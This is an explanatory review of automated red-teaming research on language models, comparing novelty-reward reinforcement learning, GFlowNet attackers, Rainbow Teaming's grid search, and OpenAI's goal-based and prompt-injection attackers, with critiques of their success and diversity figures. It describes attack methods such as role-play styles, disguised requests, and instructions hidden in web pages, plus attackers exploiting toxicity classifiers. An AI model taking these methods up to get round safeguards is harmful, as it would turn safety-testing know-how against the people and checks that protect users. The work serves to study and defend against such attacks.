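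The paper also stresses that its tuned model resists other reinforcement-learning attackers, but this is weak evidence because the novelty method's success rate was already 0% before any tuning, and plain reinforcement learning's fell to 0% after tuning on any set of test cases. The few-shot attacks are a better test because their results depended on the tuning set: new few-shot attacks succeeded 15.18% of the time after tuning on few-shot test cases, but 1.68% of the time after tuning on the retrained GFlowNet's test cases. The tuned model kept its scores on six general benchmarks, but none of them measures whether it had begun to refuse harmless requests.

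### Did the novelty method break Llama-2?

The two papers give conflicting results for Llama-2-7b-chat, a Meta model with extensive safety training. Hong and colleagues reported 196 test cases that drew toxic replies. Lee and colleagues reported none for the same method, and no test case from the finished attacker scored above 0.2.

Hong and colleagues counted everything the attacker generated during training, while Lee and colleagues measured the finished attacker. This difference cannot explain the gap between their results, because Lee and colleagues also searched the training output and found nothing that passed their filter.

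The classifiers are a better explanation. Hong and colleagues used a small model trained on ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written hate speech, because Meta had used it to evaluate Llama-2. Most of the responses they printed as successes are polite corrections. In one, the attacker asked how to tell whether a cat was a good friend, and Llama-2 replied that cats cannot be friends with humans because they are not sentient. The classifier gave this wrong and rather odd, but not toxic, answer a toxicity probability of 0.99.

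Such replies were easy to obtain because Llama-2 had instructions to explain why whenever a question made no sense. An attacker that wrote slightly incoherent questions could trigger a stock explanation, which the classifier often misclassified as abuse. Hong and colleagues also asked 16 people to provoke toxic replies, and none of their 100 attempts scored above 0.5. They present this result as a strength of automation. A simpler explanation is that the people were looking for real toxicity, not the classifier's mistakes.

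Lee and colleagues found the same problem with another classifier. They trained a GFlowNet attacker against Llama-2, with a RoBERTa hate-speech classifier as the judge. The attacker learned to elicit flat refusals. In the printed examples, RoBERTa scored these refusals between 0.72 and 0.96, while Llama-Guard scored them at 0.02 or less. Plain reinforcement learning and the novelty method exploited the same weakness. Running Llama-Guard on the 196 replies would settle the dispute, but the printed examples give little reason to believe that the novelty method made Llama-2 produce harmful replies.

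RoBERTa also judged the replies in both papers' experiments on GPT-2 and Dolly. Hong and colleagues compared it with GPT-4 on Dolly's replies, and their labels matched about 75% of the time. As their agreement table is labelled, GPT-4 labelled as harmless 47% of the replies that RoBERTa had flagged, but the precision reported beside the table, 0.71, implies 29%. Either figure means many false alarms, so the exact success rates are unreliable. Dolly's weaknesses were still real, since it did produce plainly offensive replies.

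According to MIT CSAIL's news page, the researchers wanted to try a large language model as the classifier in future work. Llama-Guard is one such classifier, and later studies commonly use its successors or similar models.

### GFlowNets can collapse too

A GFlowNet attacker samples in proportion to reward only at the optimum, which training may not reach. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) reports that these attackers are unstable and prone to mode collapse. One cause is that the attacker must estimate the normalizing constant, Z, over an enormous space of possible texts. If the estimate is too low, the loss pushes up the probability of whatever is in the batch, regardless of its reward.

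Their solution compares test cases in pairs:

L(x₁, x₂) = ( log( p(x₁) / p(x₂) ) − log( R(x₁) / R(x₂) ) )²

Z cancels out, and the optimum stays the same. In the example with rewards of 4 and 1, the attacker only has to learn that the first test case should be four times as likely as the second. Kwon and colleagues also ignore pairs with nearly equal rewards, since random variation in replies or classifier scores could cause the difference.

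They then replaced the reference-model factor p_ref(x) with a fluency threshold. A test case earns no reward if its least likely words are too improbable, and otherwise its fluency does not affect the reward.

The comparison below used 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models as attacker and target, and a newer version of Llama-Guard as judge. The success rate is the share of 1,024 test cases from the trained attacker that succeeded, averaged over three runs. To count unique attacks, the researchers grouped successful test cases with similar embeddings and counted the groups.

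| Method | Attack success (%) | Unique attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 91.7 | 3 |
| Novelty method | 36.8 | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8 | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6 | 134 |

Rainbow Teaming, which searches a fixed grid of topics and styles, found 33 unique attacks, with a 66.1% success rate. The novelty method produced barely more variety here than plain reinforcement learning and had much less success. Kwon and colleagues describe the GFlowNet baseline as trajectory balance with a buffer and mention no retraining stage, so that row isn't a test of the full 2024 method.

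Their ablations suggest that the fluency test mattered most. With the original loss, replacing the reference-model factor with this test raised the number of unique attacks from 14 to 67. Switching to the pairwise loss raised it to 108, and ignoring near-equal pairs raised it to 121. Subtracting the batch average instead of comparing pairs gave 106, about the same as the pairwise loss alone. The factor that ties the attacker to its reference model, which Perez and colleagues had added to prevent collapse, was a major limit on variety here. Some control on fluency was still necessary, since without any the attacker exploited the classifier's scores for gibberish and found no successful attacks.

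Stable-GFlowNet's attacks were also harder to defend against. They still succeeded 22.5% of the time against a model safety-tuned on the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks. When the model was tuned on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks instead, the ordinary GFlowNet's success rate fell to 0.03%. Transfer to other models varied widely between runs. On Llama-3.2-3B, the success rate averaged 15% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points.

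In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (August 2026), Ozcam, Onen and colleagues applied the two-stage 2024 method to newer models, using Qwen3-1.7B to attack Gemma3-4b. GFlowNet training and retraining together raised attack success from 8% to 79% of the generated test cases. Average similarity between test cases fell from 0.62 to 0.54, so the attacker became more successful without losing variety. The researchers still consider 0.54 too high. They do not report results for the two stages separately.

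In Ozcam and colleagues' experiments, changing the classifier from Qwen3Guard to Llama-Guard lowered success and increased variety for the English attacks, but did the opposite for the Turkish ones. The English attacks kept their high success rate on the larger Gemma3-12b, while the Turkish attacks lost much of theirs. Ozcam and colleagues attribute this to the greater similarity among the Turkish attacks, but they used only one attacker per language, so the language itself could equally be the cause.

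## Fixing the kinds of attack before searching for them

With novelty rewards and GFlowNets, the attacker model has to discover the kinds of attack during training. Another approach is to list the kinds first and then search for a working attack of each kind. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) does this without training an attacker model.

### A grid of attacks

The search adapts MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). MAP-Elites sorts solutions into cells by features the user chooses and keeps the best one found so far in each cell, whereas an ordinary optimiser looks for the single best solution overall. A mediocre solution therefore survives in MAP-Elites if no better one has been found for that cell.

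Samvelyan and colleagues crossed 10 risk categories, such as criminal planning, with 10 attack styles, such as role play. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt, and each iteration tries to improve a cell:

1. The program draws a parent prompt at random from the grid and picks a different cell as the destination. It favours destinations whose current prompt works poorly.
2. The attacker model, an off-the-shelf Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, rewrites the parent twice, first to fit the destination's risk category and then to fit its attack style.
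3. The program discards the new prompt if its wording is too close to the parent's, as measured by BLEU.
4. The target model replies to the new prompt.
5. Another copy of Llama 2 acts as judge. It compares this reply with the reply to the prompt already in the destination cell, and the prompt that drew the more harmful reply keeps the place.

Rewriting prompts across cells allows a successful attack in one category to be the starting point for attacks in another. Two simpler versions, one that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that rewrote prompts only within their own cell, were less successful.

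The judge compares replies because a numerical score is easier to exploit. When Samvelyan and colleagues used Llama Guard's score instead, the attack success rate was higher as measured by Llama Guard but lower as measured by GPT-4. The scores also soon reached their maximum, after which the grid hardly changed.

### Success per cell and success per sample

After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 classified Llama 2-chat 7B's replies to about 92% of the 100 prompts in the grid as unsafe. The rate was about the same for Llama 3-Instruct 8B and reached 98% for two less cautious models.

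These figures are not comparable with the 42.3% from 2022. Perez and colleagues counted every test case in a sample from the trained attacker, while Samvelyan and colleagues counted only the prompt that remained in each cell at the end. Most of their runs processed 16 prompts per iteration, for a total of 32,000 candidates, or 320 per cell. The similarity filter removed about 24% of them, so each cell's final prompt was selected from roughly 240.

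Suppose that each candidate succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and that the judge always keeps a success once it appears. The chance that a cell ends with a successful prompt is

1 − (1 − p)^240

If p is 1%, this comes to 91%. An attacker that fails 99 times in 100 could therefore fill almost as much of the grid as Rainbow Teaming did. Real candidates are not independent, because later ones descend from earlier winners, but the example shows how much selection can raise the figure. But the 2022 attacker with 42.3% success might fill only a few cells, since most of its questions were about being invisible. The targets also differed, as Llama 2 had extensive safety training and the 2022 chatbot had none.

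Success per cell also depends on how broad the cells are, because eliciting some unsafe reply about crime is much easier than eliciting a particular one. Samvelyan and colleagues ran a version of their method on JailbreakBench, a benchmark of 100 specific harmful behaviours, with 10 prompts for each behaviour and four replies to each prompt. At least one prompt worked for 41 of the behaviours according to Llama Guard, but for only 7 according to the benchmark's own classifier. This was still better than PAIR, a method that repeatedly refines prompts for one goal, which succeeded on 11 and 1 respectively with the same attacker model.

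A search that keeps the prompts a judge marks as successful also keeps those the judge marks wrongly. In a cybersecurity version, the automatic judge marked every prompt in the final grids as a success, while human experts accepted between 80% and 94%, depending on the target. The main safety results look more reliable. On a mixed sample of 100 prompts and replies, human annotators labeled 70% unsafe and GPT-4 labeled 66% unsafe, although the annotators were four of the paper's authors.

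### The tradeoff inside the grid

Two prompts in different cells can still be nearly the same because the categories overlap. The program also assigns the cell before the attacker model writes the prompt, and it never checks that the prompt belongs there.

When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the similarity filter, success rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79 and the compression ratio, which is higher when texts repeat one another, rose from 3.1 to 6.4. The search had reused its most effective prompts across many cells. Most of the variety in wording therefore depended on the filter rather than the grid, and the last seven percentage points of success came with a large loss of diversity, much as in 2022.

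The filter is a weak safeguard because it compares a new prompt only with its parent. The prompt may still resemble its grandparent or a sibling in another cell, and BLEU can miss a paraphrase. The evidence that the risk categories are distinct is better. Llama Guard counted an attack as successful only if the reply violated the cell's own risk category, and the success rate against Llama 2-chat 7B was still 95%. The attack styles had no equivalent check.

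### Tuning the target on the results

Samvelyan and colleagues filled 15 grids with attacks on Llama 2-chat 7B, then tuned the model to refuse the 1,200 prompts from 12 of them. On the 300 prompts from the other three grids, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. The model's scores for mathematics, general knowledge and helpfulness barely changed. But attacks from a new search against the tuned model still succeeded 39% of the time.

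The two results differ partly because they count attempts differently. Each held-out prompt is a single attempt, while each cell in a fresh search gets hundreds. Under the simple formula above, filling 39% of the cells requires a success rate of only 0.2% per candidate, compared with about 1% before tuning. By that estimate, tuning made the model about five times harder to attack, not three hundred times. The held-out prompts also came from the same kind of search against the same untuned model, so they probably resembled the training prompts. The 39% therefore better indicates how the model would fare against an attacker who adapts.

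Samvelyan (2024) reports in the doctoral thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* that the method helped evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

### What the grid leaves out

The search cannot add categories that its designers did not name, a limitation that Samvelyan and colleagues list. This matters because a grid of harmful topics and known tricks has no obvious cell for the harmless question about being invisible, which worked as an attack in the 2022 experiment.

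A full grid therefore shows that the target has at least one weakness of each listed kind, but it cannot show that the list is complete. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026), which applies MAP-Elites to models that grade reasoning step by step, acknowledges that its 5 × 5 grid does not cover the space of possible texts, and the same is true of a 10 × 10 grid.

*T-MAP* (2026) still uses a grid of risk categories and attack styles, but it tests agents and counts an attack as successful when the agent carries out a harmful series of actions with software tools. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) drops the grid and groups prompts into "species" by their text. This avoids naming categories in advance, but prompts with different wording can still use the same strategy.

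*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) kept the grid but let each cell store every sufficiently different prompt whose reply has more than a 0.6 probability of being unsafe, according to a small version of Llama Guard. This removes the limit of 100 prompts. Against Ministral-8B, RainbowPlus generated 20 candidates per iteration and collected an average of 10,418 prompts in 1,000 iterations, about half of those it generated.

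The paper's abstract reports 10,418 prompts and a success rate of 95.55%, against 54.36% for Rainbow Teaming, but the 95.55% is for a variant that counts only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell. With the same starting data, the full archive had a success rate of 87.39%. The diversity score was about the same for both methods, but Dang and colleagues also computed it on one prompt per cell, so it is weak evidence of how varied the other 10,000 or so prompts are.

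The comparison with Rainbow Teaming has other weaknesses. On Gemma-2-9b-it, where the gap in success was widest, RainbowPlus ran for an average of 8.4 hours and Rainbow Teaming for 1.2, so some of the gap may come from extra search. RainbowPlus also returned to numerical scores, which Samvelyan and colleagues had found easy to exploit. A larger Llama Guard model judged the final results, and it may share some of the smaller model's errors.

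### Varied goals first, then training

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) first used a language model to produce thousands of goals, either from a few examples or from an existing set of human attacks. Each goal came with a criterion that another model could check by answering a yes-or-no question about the target's reply. The goals did not have to work as attacks, because reinforcement learning would then train a model to write attacks that did.

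The attacker then learned to write attacks for a given goal. In the full method, it made five attempts in a row, saw its earlier attempts each time, and earned more for a new attempt that differed from them. The reward was a product:

R = R_success × R_example × R_difference × R_length

R_example keeps the first attempt close to a sample attack for the goal, R_difference applies to later attempts, and R_length discourages padding. Multiplying the terms stops the attacker from neglecting one of them. A success score of 0.9 and a difference score of 0.1 give a product of 0.09, while scores of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.30, more than three times as much, although the sums are almost equal (1.0 and 1.1).

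Beutel and colleagues wanted the attempts to differ in style, since the goals already supplied different topics. They took the embeddings of all the goals in a training batch, found the directions that those embeddings span, and removed these directions from each attack's embedding:

φ_style(x) = φ(x) − φ(x)P

where P projects onto the goal directions. R_difference is 1 minus the greatest similarity between the new attempt's style embedding and those of the earlier attempts. Unlike the novelty reward of Hong and colleagues, this one covers only attempts at the same goal, so an attacker could reuse the same five styles for every goal without penalty.

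The researchers trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. At test time, each attacker made ten attempts at each of 654 held-out goals for eliciting unsafe replies. The success rates below count all of these attempts, so they are more comparable to the 2022 figures than Rainbow Teaming's are. OpenAI's moderation classifier judged the replies. Results for trained attackers are averages over three training runs.

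| Method | Attack success (%) | Embedding distance | Style distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker with one example | 1 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty method | 69 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Goals and example reward, one attempt | 89 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Five attempts, overall difference | 86 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Five attempts, style difference | 79 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

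The full method's success rate was 17 percentage points lower than plain reinforcement learning's, but its attacks were much more varied, though still less varied than the untrained attacker's. The novelty method's success varied widely between runs, and the researchers found its attacks fairly uniform when they read them. Plain reinforcement learning and the five-attempt method both score 100% if only the best of the ten attempts counts, another case where selecting the best attempt hides a large difference between attackers.

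However, most attacks did not match their goals. By the goal's own criterion, the one-attempt version succeeded 15% of the time and the five-attempt versions only 3%. The success reward was the average of the goal criterion and the moderation score, so an attacker could get half of it for any harmful reply, whatever the goal. Beutel and colleagues say that this reduced diversity. The list of goals therefore accounts for less of the variety in the table than the method's design would suggest. In an ablation, the example reward also contributed more to diversity than the goal criterion did.

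The method worked more as intended on indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material, such as a web page, that the target reads while doing a task for someone else. The goal criterion was the only measure of success here. With the style reward, training raised success from 2% to 35%, while embedding distance fell only from 0.23 to 0.20. With the overall difference reward, success was 42%, but style distance was 0.50, compared with 0.62 for the style reward. The researchers could not run plain reinforcement learning or the novelty method on this task because no general classifier can recognise success at every goal.

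### A general-purpose attacker

Padmakumar and colleagues extended the idea of supplying variety from outside. For each goal, a large model wrote specific examples and ways to disguise the request, and the attacker's instructions combined one example with one disguise. The large model also wrote a checklist for judging the replies, so adding a new goal required only a description in ordinary language.

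Training raised the attacker's average success rate from 33.89% to 85% on the kinds of goal used in training, but only from 20.87% to 29.35% on six other kinds, such as generating malware. These are success rates per individual attack, and the untrained baseline received the same detailed instructions.

Successful attacks from the untrained model were still slightly more varied than those from the best trained attackers, as measured by average embedding similarity within each goal. But among the trained attackers, the more successful ones tended to be more diverse, possibly because a weak attacker succeeds with only a few of the disguises it receives, while a stronger one can make more of them work. This trend comes from only three attackers, each trained once, so it is weak evidence against a general tradeoff.

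The diversity reward that made some of their runs collapse compared each new attack with a fixed set of attacks from the untrained model. Where it worked, successful attacks became more varied than the untrained model's, while success on the training goals fell slightly. But it ruined the configuration that had performed best without it. Because the comparison set is fixed, an attacker can also move away from it once and then repeat itself with no further loss of reward. Comparing new attacks with a record of the attacker's own output avoids this weakness.

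### Varying the targets

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) attacks mainly through prompt injection. Its training varied the tasks, goals and targets. In preliminary experiments with one target, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies, even though the target was training too. Tava reported similar narrowing with a single co-trained target.

Wallace and colleagues therefore trained the attacker against many targets at once, including some highly resistant to particular kinds of attack. An attack that beats one target may fail on another, so the attacker earns less reward by repeating the same attack. The attacker could also test drafts on the current target before submitting a final attack, which let it look for that target's weaknesses.

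To check whether this worked, the researchers trained an early version against nine fixed targets and replayed the attacks it found for each target on the other eight. Many did not transfer, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to its targets. But an attacker that used only one attack for each target could produce the same result, so the test does not measure variety against any single target. To judge that, the researchers read samples and saw strong diversity even within the same task. They gave no diversity score and no measured comparison with single-target training. They measured success more extensively, and found that GPT-Red succeeded more often than human red teamers on held-out prompt-injection scenarios.
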